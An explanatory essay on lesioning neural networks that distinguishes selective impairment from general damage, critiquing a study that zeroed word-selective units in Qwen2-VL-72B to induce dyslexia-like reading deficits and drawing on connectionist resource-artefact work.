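# Telling selective impairment from general damage when a neural network is lesioned

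## What would make a lesion selective rather than merely damaging?

In a lesion study, researchers switch off part of a trained neural network and record which tasks it then does worse, hoping to learn what that part did. They borrowed the method from neuropsychology, where researchers study people with brain injuries. The abilities a patient has lost and kept constrain theories about the structure of the healthy mind, as the philosopher Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

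A deficit after a lesion does not by itself show that the lesion was selective. If a network reads badly after a lesion, the lesion may have removed something that reading depends on, or it may have weakened the whole network, with reading the first ability to fail. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber suspected that any cortical lesion large enough to cause symptoms has both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which perhaps depends on its size.

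### Units, layers and lesions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs another vector. A *unit* is one number in a layer's output. Its value changes with the input, but its place in the list stays the same. Most papers use the word "neuron", but loosely. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), it can mean a single dimension of any activation, where an activation is any value the network computes on the way to its answer. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also counts the rows and columns of weight matrices as neurons. Weights are not units in the sense used here.

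A *lesion*, or ablation, usually holds chosen units at zero whatever the input. Let $S$ be the set of chosen units and $n_i(x)$ the value of unit $i$ on input $x$. The lesioned network then uses

$$\tilde n_i(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in S \\ n_i(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is in essence how Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) write it in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. Nothing else changes. The weights stay as they were, nobody retrains the network, and the later layers receive a vector with some permanent zeros in it.

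*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that setting a lesioned unit to zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect zero to be the unit's neutral state. For example, a unit that stays near 5 on every input carries almost no information for the later layers, yet setting it to zero gives them a vector unlike any they received in training. Some researchers therefore replace a unit's value with its average, its value on a different input, or the constant that does the least harm.

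Another reason to expect collateral damage is that single units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Switching off a unit because it responds to words may also remove its contribution to other things.

### One image and one question

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes lesioning the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL to make it read badly. An item like those used in the study might show the letter string "ablood" in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and ask whether it is a real English word or a made-up one.

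The *vision encoder* comes first. It has about 675 million parameters (adjustable weights) in every size of Qwen2-VL. It cuts the image into 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder's blocks then update each vector using information from the others, so the vector for a patch showing half of a "b" can carry information about the other half.

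The *projection layer*, called the visual merger in Qwen2-VL, comes next. This small network compresses each 2-by-2 group of neighbouring patch vectors into one vector of the width the language model uses, so 256 vectors become 64. One marker is added before them and another after, so the image enters the language model as 66 tokens (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*). A token is one position in the model's input sequence. In text, it is a word or part of a word.

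The *language decoder* receives a single sequence, in which the image vectors sit alongside the vectors for the words of the question. (*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the successor model, Qwen2.5-VL.) The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, 80 of them in the version with 72 billion parameters. Every block has a self-attention part and an MLP part, short for multi-layer perceptron. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues describe a block with two additions:

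$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Here $h$ holds the current vectors for all positions. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP transforms each position separately. For the model to answer the question about "ablood", attention has to carry information about the letters from the image positions to the position where the answer begins. After the last block, the model turns the vector at that position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

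Each part adds its result to a running total and leaves the rest in place, so switching off a few units in one block usually spares most of what earlier blocks contributed. But later blocks then compute from a slightly wrong total, and a small error can spread a long way through 80 blocks.

The word "projection" needs some care. Engineers use it for almost any multiplication by a weight matrix. In many current models the MLP computes

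$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three matrices are the gate, up and down projections, and attention has projection matrices of its own. Honarmand and colleagues lesioned four types of layer. In the model's code, the names of three of them contain "proj": attn.proj in the vision encoder, and self_attn.o_proj and mlp.gate_proj in the decoder. The fourth is visual.merger.mlp, and that one, the only name without "proj" in it, is the projection layer. From here on, "projection layer" means the link between encoder and decoder and nothing else.

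A lesion's position in this chain limits what it can affect. A question without an image never passes through the encoder or the projection layer, so a lesion in either cannot affect how the model answers it. Every question passes through the decoder. In Qwen2-VL, image information reaches the decoder only through the encoder and then the projection layer. Newer designs follow this chain somewhat less strictly. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps the three parts but also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the decoder.

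### Two explanations of the same fallen score

Researchers who lesion a set of units usually suspect that those units serve a *target task*, such as reading. They compare performance on that task with performance on a *control task*, such as solving visual puzzles, which the lesion should not impair if their suspicion is right. We call the target and control scores after the lesion $s_T$ and $s_C$.

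Under *general damage*, a lesion changes only one quantity that matters, the network's remaining capacity $r$, and each score is an increasing function of it:

$$s_T = f_T(r), \qquad s_C = f_C(r).$$

Each task's score is a function of the remaining capacity $r$, and the two functions can have quite different shapes. One score may stay steady until half the capacity is gone, while the other falls immediately. But the lesion affects both scores only through $r$, so two lesions that leave the same $r$ must produce the same pair of scores, wherever they are in the network.

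Under *selective impairment*, the lesion also removes something that the target task needs more than the control task does. If $q$ is the amount of it that remains, then

$$s_T = f_T(r, q), \qquad s_C = f_C(r, q),$$

and a loss of $q$ costs the target task more. In the purest case the control task does not depend on $q$ at all. For the hypothesis to say anything new, $q$ must be able to change while $r$ stays put. If the two always fell together, $q$ would just be $r$ under another name.

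A selective impairment can occur alongside general damage, since a lesion can lower both quantities, and probably most lesions do. The dispute is over whether the change in $r$ alone could explain the scores. This is hard to settle because nobody can measure $r$ directly and the general hypothesis does not specify the shape of either curve.

Whether damage counts as general also depends on which tasks are compared. A lesion of the vision encoder that blurred every image would impair both reading from images and solving visual puzzles, so a researcher comparing only those two tasks would call the damage general. Someone comparing reading from images with arithmetic in plain text would find a large selective effect.

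Real lesions come close to both extremes. Qin and colleagues searched language models for the smallest set of units whose loss would disable them. In Qwen2.5-72B, setting just three units to zero reduced the model's scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of graduate-level science, code writing, mathematics and following instructions. The size of a lesion is evidently a poor guide to how specific it is. At the other extreme, Han, Andreas and colleagues found that disabling the units most important for one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks outside language by less than 0.5% (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026).

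### Single and double dissociation

Most results are less clear-cut, and neuropsychologists describe them as single or double dissociations. In a *single dissociation*, a lesion harms one task and spares another, or harms it much less. In a *double dissociation*, one lesion harms task A more than task B, and another harms B more than A. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea back at least to the physician Bouillaud in 1825. Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, arguing that a single dissociation might show only that one ability is more vulnerable than another to the same lesion.

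Invented numbers make the point easier to see. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Reading (target) | Puzzles (control) |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 90 | 90 |
| Lesion 1 | 60 | 88 |
| Lesion 2 | 85 | 55 |

After lesion 1, the reading score falls from 90 to 60. Both hypotheses predict a fall, so this result alone barely helps us tell which is true.

Lesion 1 lowers the reading score from 90 to 60 but the puzzle score only from 90 to 88. This is a single dissociation, but general damage can also produce it. Suppose the lesion leaves the network with 70% of its capacity, and that this is enough to score 88 on puzzles but only 60 on reading. The general-damage hypothesis allows scores on different tasks to fall at different rates as capacity shrinks. Equal scores before the lesion don't rule this out, because the tasks can still differ in how much capacity the network can lose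 before their scores fall.

Something similar happens in rats. Davies recounts that Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze. The habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex would therefore fail at the complex maze and manage the simpler one, wherever the lesion was. Because the location didn't matter, this difference is not evidence of a region specialized for complex mazes.

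The results of the second lesion show that general damage alone cannot explain the scores in the table, provided that each score rises with capacity. The reading score is higher after lesion 2 than after lesion 1 (85 against 60), which would mean that lesion 2 left more capacity, but the puzzle score is lower (55 against 88), which would mean that it left less. Both cannot be true, whatever the shapes of the two curves, so at least one other quantity must also affect the scores.

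This argument depends on comparing scores down the columns, but the usual definition of double dissociation requires only a comparison along the rows. Suppose lesion 2 had instead left reading at 40 and puzzles at 20. Lesion 1 would still harm reading more than puzzles, and lesion 2 would still harm puzzles more than reading, which satisfies the definition. Yet both scores would be lower after lesion 2 than after lesion 1, and a single capacity that fell further after lesion 2 could account for all four numbers. Neuropsychologists call this kind of apparent dissociation a resource artefact. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore treats the reversal between lesions, on each task separately, as the pattern that matters.

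The differences also have to be larger than chance would produce. Bates and colleagues show that a clear reversal between two patients can fail to recur when the tests are unreliable, and a network's score on a few dozen items is similarly unreliable.

A solid reversal rules out a single shared capacity as the full explanation, but it doesn't show that reading and puzzles use separate components. Both tasks might use the same two components, with reading relying more on one and puzzles on the other. That would still count as selective impairment as defined above, which requires only that the target task rely more on what the lesion removed than the other task does.

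### What hangs on the answer

Researchers lesion neural networks to support claims that particular units carry a particular ability. Honarmand and colleagues, for instance, conclude that they have found a "reading-selective subnetwork", a counterpart to a region of the human brain that specialises in written words. Such a claim makes two points, which Davies separates in Teuber's work on the brain. The first is localisation, meaning that reading depends more on these units than on others, which researchers can test by lesioning other parts of the network. The second is dedication, meaning that these units serve reading but not everything else, which researchers can test with control tasks.

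A drop in the target score does not by itself show that a lesion is selective. The three units that Qin and colleagues found are necessary for writing code, since the model writes no working code when they are lesioned, but this doesn't show they are specific to coding. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), researchers frequently switch off one attention head (one of the parallel components of a self-attention layer) and take the drop in performance as evidence that the head is responsible for some computation. The paper argues that, to support that claim, the drop must also exceed the effect of matched control lesions on data not used to choose the head.

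*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which removes a pattern of activity that had failed an earlier screening. If removing it had also changed the model's behaviour, the intervention would have been disturbing the model "in some generic way". If general damage is enough to explain why a lesion impairs reading, the result shows how fragile reading is in that network, and the function of the lesioned units remains unknown.

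## What happened when vision-language models were lesioned to impair reading?

Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading in people whose general intelligence is normal. Researchers often link it to weak activity in the visual word form area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, but nobody can ethically switch it off in a volunteer to see whether dyslexia follows. Honarmand and colleagues tried the equivalent on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B. They identified units that respond strongly to images of words, set them to zero, and tested the model on reading and on two tasks that a reading problem should not affect.

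### Finding units that respond to words

The search began with a localiser from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the visual word form area by showing people written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and looking for tissue that responds more to the words than to the rest. Honarmand and colleagues showed the model the same four kinds of picture, taken from a 2016 study by the neuroscientist Zeynep Saygin and colleagues, and recorded how each unit responded. For every unit they computed a t-statistic, which in its usual form is

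$$t = \frac{\bar n_W - \bar n_O}{\sqrt{s_W^2/m_W + s_O^2/m_O}}.$$

Here $\bar n_W$ is the unit's average response to words and $\bar n_O$ is its average response to the other pictures. The $s^2$ terms measure how much the responses vary within each group, and $m_W$ and $m_O$ are the numbers of pictures in each group. A unit that averages 5 for words and 3 for everything else gets a high $t$ if its responses are steady and a low one if they swing between 0 and 10. The researchers ranked the units by $t$ and lesioned them starting with the highest.

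A high rank shows that a unit responds to words, but not that reading depends on it, which is what the lesion tests. The ranking also mixes units that detect words with units that detect something more like print, because it compares words with the other three categories together. For example, suppose a unit responds at 10 to words, 10 to scrambled words, and 1 each to faces and objects. With equal numbers of each picture, its average for the other categories is 4, so it can rank high even though it responds equally to words and scrambled words. The lesion probably included some units of this kind.

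### Growing the lesion until reading failed

The lesioned units are outputs of the gate projection in the MLPs of the decoder's 80 blocks. The activation function in Qwen2's MLP maps zero to zero, so setting a gate output to zero also zeroes the matching entry in the product of the activated gate and the up projection's output.

Starting with no lesion, Honarmand and colleagues zeroed a growing share of the top-ranked units. At each step they tested the model on the Rapid Online Assessment of Reading (ROAR), in which the task is to judge whether a letter string such as "ablood" is a real word. They stopped when accuracy fell below 65%, the score they treat as the threshold for dyslexia. By then they had zeroed 6.89% of the decoder's MLP units. They used 400 words to set the size of the lesion and kept 100 others for the final score.

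Because of this stopping rule, failure on ROAR is not much of a finding by itself. Almost any ordering of the units, even a random one, would bring accuracy below 65% if the researchers went far enough down the list. The held-out words largely rule out a narrower worry, that a chance dip on the 400 training words stopped the search too early. The lesioned model read the new words badly too, and the researchers tuned only one number, so there was little room to overfit. But evidence that the lesion was selective has to come from tasks that weren't used to set its size.

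The researchers call the lesioned units a "minimal subnetwork", but the set is minimal only for this one ranking of units. Qin and colleagues disabled a language model of about the same size by lesioning just three units. So 6.89% is not an estimate of how much of the network is used for reading.

### The two control tasks

The first control task was Raven's Progressive Matrices (RAVEN), a non-verbal intelligence test. Each item is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the model picks the option that completes the pattern. The study used the twelve puzzles in the test's easy section.

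The second was Kempler's Sentence Comprehension Test, which clinicians use to assess grammar. The person hears or reads a sentence such as "The cow chases the pig and the duck" and chooses the picture that matches it. Honarmand and colleagues gave the model the pictures as an image and the sentence as text, so the sentence went straight to the decoder without passing through the vision encoder. The model had to understand the sentence and look at the pictures, but it did not have to read the sentence from an image. Kempler therefore complements ROAR, because general damage to the model's language or its use of images should lower its Kempler score.

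| Lesion | ROAR | RAVEN | Kempler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-selective units in the decoder MLPs | −32% | no significant change | +10% |
| Same number of random units, same layers | −21% | −21% | −13% |
| Same number of random units, whole network | largely incoherent or empty output | same | same |

Honarmand and colleagues describe these as changes in "normalized accuracy" but never define the term. The caption to their results figure gives the lesioned model's accuracy relative to the intact model's. So −32% most likely means that the lesioned model got 68% as many items right as the intact one, although it could mean a loss of 32 percentage points. The 65% threshold does little to settle this, because both readings are compatible with the word-selective lesion taking the ROAR score below it and the random lesion in the same layers not doing so. The first reading requires the intact model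 to have scored between about 82% and 96%, and the second between 86% and 97%. If the researchers instead rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, the intact model would have scored only about 70%, which is hard to believe of a model they chose partly for its skill at reading text.

The ambiguity matters most when comparing tasks. If the intact model solved only half the RAVEN puzzles, a 21% relative loss would be about ten percentage points, roughly half the drop that the same relative loss would be on ROAR.

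The rise on Kempler is hard to reconcile with the general-damage hypothesis, under which a loss of capacity should never raise a score. Honarmand and colleagues connect the rise with reports that some dyslexic people have preserved or enhanced visual-spatial abilities. It might also come from a few items that the intact model happened to get wrong, but other researchers have seen similar gains. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) describes interventions on the pathway that carries text from images in several newer models. In the smallest Qwen3-VL model, altering five directions of activity in one layer improved counting by 5.6 percentage points but lowered scores by 6 points on each of two other tests, one of spatial relations and one of questions about everyday photographs. Interfering with how a model handles text can apparently improve its performance on another task, though the measured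 harm depends on which other tasks the researchers include.

### What the random units add

In the first two rows of the table, the word-selective lesion impairs reading by 11 percentage points more than the random lesion, which itself produces two-thirds as much loss. The two lesions differ about twice as much on the control tasks, by about 21 points on RAVEN and 23 on Kempler. If RAVEN had fallen by 21% after both lesions, the study would have shown little more than that zeroing word-selective units is somewhat more harmful than the random lesion. The case for selectivity therefore rests at least as much on the spared puzzles as on the extra loss in reading.

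Taken at face value, the two rows also show a reversal that a single shared capacity cannot explain. ROAR is lower after the word-selective lesion than after the random one, while RAVEN is higher. The random lesion left the model reading somewhat better than the word-selective lesion did, but this does not weaken the comparison, because a random lesion large enough to bring ROAR below 65% would presumably have lowered RAVEN even further.

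The trouble is that the second row is an average over different random lesions, and they seem to have varied enormously. The published p-values allow a rough estimate. According to the paper's appendix, every result is an average over 20 runs, which the researchers compared with the intact model's score in a one-tailed t-test. For 20 runs with average loss $d$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$t = \frac{d}{s/\sqrt{20}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{d\sqrt{20}}{t}.$$

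Random lesions cause an average loss of 21% on ROAR, with a p-value just under 0.003, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.1 and a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 32 points for both RAVEN and Kempler. With a spread that wide, the 21% average may not describe a typical random lesion.

In a hypothetical case, 13 of the 20 random lesions do no harm and the other seven reduce the model's scores on both reading and puzzles by 60%. The average loss would be 21% on each task, with a standard deviation of about 29. A harmless random lesion leaves both scores at 100% of normal, the word-selective lesion leaves reading at 68% and puzzles at 100%, and a harmful random lesion leaves both at 40%. Neither score rises at any step in that order, so one shrinking capacity could explain every lesion, provided that reading fails before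 puzzles do. The reversal in the table would then come entirely from averaging. Checking whether this happened would require the individual scores of the 20 random lesions, not just their averages.

*Modeling dyslexia using vision language models* (Honarmand, 2025), an earlier abstract from the same project, reported that lesioning a comparable number of random units "barely affects ROAR and RAVEN performance". It was written for a doctoral examination in August 2025. Six weeks later, the paper reported that random lesions lowered both scores by 21%. The abstract doesn't identify the model or the size of the lesion, so the two results may come from different set-ups. But they also fit the suspicion that most random lesions are harmless and a few are very damaging, in which case a researcher could easily get either result depending on which units were selected.

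The control in the last row of the table is less informative. It lesioned the same number of random units but spread them over the whole network, which removed a smaller share of each layer, yet the output became largely incoherent. Honarmand and colleagues take this to confirm that the reading impairment depends on targeting word-selective units. It is better evidence that some other layers are sensitive to lesions, because this control changed where the lesioned units were as well as how they were chosen.

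### Turning the units down instead of off

Honarmand and colleagues also multiplied the activity of the same 6.89% of units by factors between −2 and 4. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a factor of 0 is the full lesion. Only the full lesion reliably produced the selective impairment. Positive factors had little effect, while negative ones severely degraded the output on every task. The paper also includes some answers from the model with the units at 3.25 times their normal activity, and these break down into stray numbers and sentence fragments. This seems inconsistent with positive factors having little effect, unless such answers were rare.

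Negative factors probably do general damage because the gate's nonlinear function passes positive values and nearly blocks negative ones. Reversing the sign therefore switches on many units that should be off, and vice versa.

The weak effect of partial reduction is more interesting because it may help distinguish lost information from general damage. A full lesion can do general damage by giving later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. That harm should build up gradually as the units approach zero, so a model with its units at a quarter of normal activity should already be somewhat impaired. But a signal at a quarter of its strength still carries the same distinctions between words, which disappear only at zero. A sharp change close to zero would therefore favour the view that the lesion removed information, though only modestly, and only if the researchers tested scaling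 factors close enough to zero to detect it.

Increasing the number of lesioned units, by contrast, steadily lowered ROAR scores but began to lower RAVEN scores only with larger masks. A selective lesion that spreads into less selective units would produce these curves, but so would general damage to a network in which reading is the more fragile ability.

### What the p-values cover

The 20 runs in the main experiment used the same model, words, puzzles and sentences, but different samples of localiser pictures to rank the units. The resulting lesions were distributed across the decoder blocks in much the same way. The standard deviation of the share of chosen units in each block never exceeded 0.03% across the 20 samples.

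So the tiny p-value for ROAR (far below 0.01) means that the model's reading would almost certainly still be impaired with a different draw of localiser pictures. It doesn't show whether the result would hold with other test items or another model. If all 20 lesions made the model fail the same two of twelve puzzles, the standard deviation would be zero and the p-value arbitrarily small, even though the failures could easily be due to which puzzles happened to be on the test. The small p-value for the rise on Kempler has the same limitation.

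RAVEN's p-value of about 0.75 comes from a one-tailed test for a decline. An average equal to the intact model's would have given 0.5, so 0.75 means that the average after lesioning was slightly higher. The puzzle score did not fall, so the result can't be explained as a drop that the test lacked the power to confirm. It remains uncertain whether twelve easy puzzles can stand in for visual reasoning.

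Honarmand and colleagues tested each task against its own baseline but report no test of the difference between tasks, which a claim of selective impairment depends on. A significant fall on one task and a non-significant fall on another do not establish that difference, since the two falls may be nearly the same size. A direct test would subtract the change in RAVEN from the change in ROAR in each run and check whether the 20 differences average zero. Reading fell 32% and puzzle performance stayed flat, so the result would almost certainly be significant, and the omission probably changes little for the main comparison.

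It matters more for a second claim in the paper, that the lesion damaged the model's handling of sound and largely spared its handling of spelling. The researchers used items that the psychologist Steven Luke and colleagues had devised for dyslexic readers. Some sound like real words, such as "beaf", and others are real words with letters swapped, such as "golve". After the lesion, accuracy fell by 8% on the sound items (p far below 0.01). On the letter-order items, the p-value was a little above 0.059, narrowly missing the usual cut-off of 0.05. These results are weak evidence that the lesion affected the two kinds of item differently. The dyslexic people in the comparison data did significantly worse on both kinds, by 9% on the sound items and 6% on the letter-order items.

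Honarmand and colleagues chose the decoder's MLPs after trying four types of layer, because lesions in the other three lowered RAVEN scores faster than ROAR scores. They describe a held-out set for the words but none for the puzzles, so they may have used the same RAVEN scores both to choose the layer type and as evidence of sparing. The resulting bias is probably small because there were only four options, but a fresh set of puzzles would have removed it.

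### Other models and later versions

The September 2025 version of the paper adds two models. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the lesion brought ROAR below the threshold, but the intact model was already below chance on the RAVEN puzzles, so the result can't show whether the lesion spares puzzle-solving. PixTral-12B, which scored 86.75% on ROAR when intact, was a better test. Lesioning its word-selective decoder MLP units significantly lowered its ROAR score but did not significantly change its RAVEN score. These results average five runs, which makes a moderate fall in RAVEN easier to miss.

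The later version reports replications in PixTral-12B and Molmo-72B. Molmo-72B has a different vision encoder from Qwen2-VL-72B, but both are built on the same language model, Qwen2-72B. Since the lesion is in the decoder, Molmo-72B is fairly similar to the original case, and PixTral is the more independent check.

The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, also has new evidence about the brain. In September 2025 the researchers had no recordings from the visual word form area to compare with the model. In the proceedings abstract, Honarmand and colleagues report that the word-selective units predict human responses in that area, and that the lesioned model resembles dyslexic readers in its sensitivity to fonts. That abstract omits the earlier phrase "unlike ablation of random units". The phrase remains in the conference poster abstract, where Honarmand and colleagues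 also report that the word-selective units predict the brain responses better than random units do.

The brain data strengthen the case that the localiser found units comparable to the human area. They are weaker evidence about the lesion's effect, because a unit can respond as the brain does and still contribute little to the model's answer. In a news item that April, EPFL (2026) said the lesioned model did better with fonts made for dyslexic readers and worse with fonts known to cause them problems. That result doesn't settle whether the impairment was selective either, because a model with general damage might also do better with clearer letters.

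Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model so far. The follow-ups EPFL described are a font optimised for the lesioned model and studies of depression and of hallucinations in Parkinson's disease. *Dyslexify* (2025) is a paper from a separate project, despite the similar name. It describes switching off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads in CLIP models, which match images to text, to stop misleading words in a picture from causing errors. In one model, word-recognition accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, to 35.5%. That lesion also impairs reading, but it cannot test the decoder result because CLIP has no language decoder.

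The closest work on a newer model is *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), which studies Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Both models rely on a small set of attention heads to transcribe text from an image, and these overlap with the heads they use to find and copy information in general. The word-selective units are MLP units rather than attention heads, so they may be more specialised. But if they also support copying in general, the two control tasks, RAVEN and Kempler, probably would not have revealed it, because in both the model chooses among pictures and never copies out what it sees.

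## Can one kind of damage make two tasks decline differently?

Many people who can walk normally can hardly run. Chater and Ganis (1991) point out in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that nobody concludes from this that running and walking use different parts of the body. Running is harder on the same lungs and legs, so someone short of breath loses it first. Similarly, a damaged network might lose reading before puzzle-solving because reading needs more of a resource that both tasks share. Tim Shallice analysed such resource artefacts in 1988, and they are the main reason a single dissociation is weak evidence that two tasks rely on different parts of a system.

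### One resource and two curves

Suppose that a reasoning item takes one step, which works with probability $r$, the network's remaining capacity. A reading item takes three such steps in a row: picking out the letters, putting them in order, and checking the result against known words. If the steps fail independently, the scores are

$$s_{\text{reasoning}} = r, \qquad s_{\text{reading}} = r^3.$$

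The intact network, with $r = 1$, performs both tasks perfectly. A lesion that reduces $r$ to 0.7 lowers the reasoning score to 0.70 and the reading score to 0.34. Anyone who saw only those two scores would probably report a reading deficit, even though the lesion damaged one thing that both tasks depend on.

With these two curves the opposite deficit can't occur, because $r^3$ is never greater than $r$ when $r$ lies between 0 and 1. Chater and Ganis argue more generally that if one task always needs more of the resource, any damage severe enough to harm the easier task will harm the harder one even more. For example, an injury that stops someone from walking presumably also stops them from running.

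But the curves may cross. Suppose instead that many units vote on each reading item, so that the score hardly changes until about half of them are gone and then collapses. A steep S-shaped curve describes this:

$$s_{\text{reading}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(r - 0.5)}}.$$

Reasoning still falls in a straight line.

| Capacity left | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
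| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The milder lesion harms reasoning more than reading, and the more severe one does the reverse. This is a double dissociation under the usual definition, which compares the two tasks within each row of the table, and a single resource produced it. Chater and Ganis write that resource artefacts cannot explain double dissociations, but they define the term by comparing two patients on each task separately. The table shows no double dissociation under their definition, because the more severe lesion leads to worse performance on both tasks.

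When curves cross like this, the task that appears selectively impaired depends on how large a lesion the researcher happened to make.

### Items learned first are lost last

In a real network, training determines the shapes of these curves. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), trained a small network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, then damaged it. The network learned two sets of 100 regular items, whose correct output was the input with its bits rearranged in a fixed order. It also learned two sets of 10 irregular items, whose correct output was random. One regular set and one irregular set appeared 20 times as often in training as the other two.

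The network learned frequent items faster than rare ones, and regular items faster than irregular ones. Frequency helps because practice on an item adjusts the weights in its favour. Regularity matters because training on one item also affects others. In Bullinaria's earlier model of reading aloud, further training on "dint" improved the partly trained network's pronunciation of "tint", because the two words need similar weights. Training on "pint" made "tint" worse, and training on "comb" made almost no difference. Irregular words are therefore learned more slowly because training on similar-looking regular words interferes with them, whereas regular words benefit from training on each other.

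These differences persist after the network gets everything right. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total, $S$, through an S-shaped function to get a value between 0 and 1. Bullinaria counted an output as correct if it was above 0.9 for a target of 1, or below 0.1 for a target of 0. These cut-offs correspond to totals of about $+2.2$ and $-2.2$. After training, the totals for frequent and regular items were well past the cut-offs, while those for rare irregular items were much closer to them.

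Now suppose a lesion removes connections at random and leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of them. In a large network the average contribution hardly changes, so the total shrinks to roughly $\alpha S$, and the output fails when

$$\alpha\,|S| < 2.2.$$

With invented totals, for example, an output with $S = 8$ fails only once 72.5% of the connections are gone, while one with $S = 3$ fails once 27% are gone. Both were correct before the lesion, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. This is another case of the resource artefact, with $\alpha$ as the resource.

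The losses therefore occurred in the reverse order of learning. Bullinaria reports much the same pattern, from this work and from earlier simulations with Nick Chater, whether the damage removed hidden units or connections, shrank all the weights, or added random noise to them. Noise changes the totals at random instead of shrinking them, but those nearest the cut-off still tend to cross it first.

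General damage could make two tasks decline differently even in a network with no specialised parts. If the network was trained less on reading than on puzzles, or if the reading items had less in common with one another than the puzzles did, reading could fail first under almost any damage.

### Small networks and heavy units

Some early simulations seemed to show double dissociations in networks with no specialised parts. Bullinaria attributes these to the networks' small size. In a small network, one hidden unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the output's total, because the other contributions partly cancel it. If one unit contributes $+10$ and the rest add up to $-6$, the total is $+4$. Removing that unit changes the total to $-6$, so the network confidently gives a wrong answer where it previously gave the right one.

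Bullinaria measured this by dividing each contribution by its total. Many of the ratios were far above 1 in networks with 30 hidden units, but very few exceeded 1 in networks with 100. Lesioning the smaller networks made accuracy on individual items vary widely, and some of this variation happened to favour irregular items over regular ones, which looked like the other half of a double dissociation. As the networks grew, these cases disappeared and only the ordinary single dissociation was left. This required tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

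Having many units protects a model from this only because the work is usually spread across them. Qin and colleagues disabled a model with 72 billion parameters by damaging three units, so the work of those three was evidently not spread across many others. Units like these might also explain why the effects of random lesions seem to have varied so much in the reading-lesion study. Checking the ratio of each unit's contribution to the total it feeds into would be a better safeguard than counting parameters.

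When using a larger network isn't feasible, Bullinaria suggests shrinking all the weights by the same factor. This approximates the average effect of removing units at random, without the chance variation in which units are removed, but it loses any information about where the damage was.

### A strong reversal from damage without a target

In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that damage to a network that produced the past tense of verbs harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of Bullinaria's pattern. Bullinaria argues that this happened because Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and the extra practice outweighed their irregularity. When the frequencies differed 20-fold, Bullinaria's own network also learned frequent irregular items before rare regular ones, and lost the irregular ones later.

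Bullinaria then trained a new set of networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying the frequency ratio over five orders of magnitude. Depending on the ratio, damage could produce a dissociation in either direction. At a ratio of around 30, a single network showed both. Removing a few hidden units or connections mostly harmed the regular items, and removing many mostly harmed the irregular ones.

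So far this is the crossing of two curves, as in the table above. But hidden-unit removal and connection removal also lowered the two kinds of item at different relative rates. By comparing particular amounts of one with particular amounts of the other, Bullinaria could get a full crossover, in which each lesion left the network better than the other lesion did on one kind of item. All of this damage was random and spread over the whole network. (David Plaut had reported a double dissociation without modules in 1995, but by damaging two different places.)

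This strong reversal was hard to produce because it required two kinds of damage and a careful balance between two properties of the items. Bullinaria asks whether anything like it happens outside a simulation, and gives one reason it might. Rare irregular words tend to drop out of a language or become regular, so the irregular words that survive are mostly frequent ones, and natural tasks can therefore confound regularity with frequency.

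The case suggests that "general damage" may cover more than one quantity. Setting units to zero and adding noise to weights might both weaken the whole network, but the relative decline on two tasks could differ between the two methods. A researcher who compares a targeted lesion with a control lesion of a different kind could mistake that difference for selectivity.

### Plotting one score against the other

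Nobody can measure $r$, but a researcher can get rid of it. If both scores rise with capacity, the control score determines $r$, and $r$ determines the target score:

$$s_T = f_T(r) = f_T\big(f_C^{-1}(s_C)\big).$$

If general damage alone explains both scores, plotting the target score against the control score must place every lesion on one rising curve, whatever its size or location, because an increasing function of an increasing function is also increasing. Donald Bamber introduced this method, state-trace analysis, in 1979. *Treatment response profiles* (Allen and Cocchini, 2017) calls such a graph a performance/performance curve. Its advantage is that every point is directly observed.

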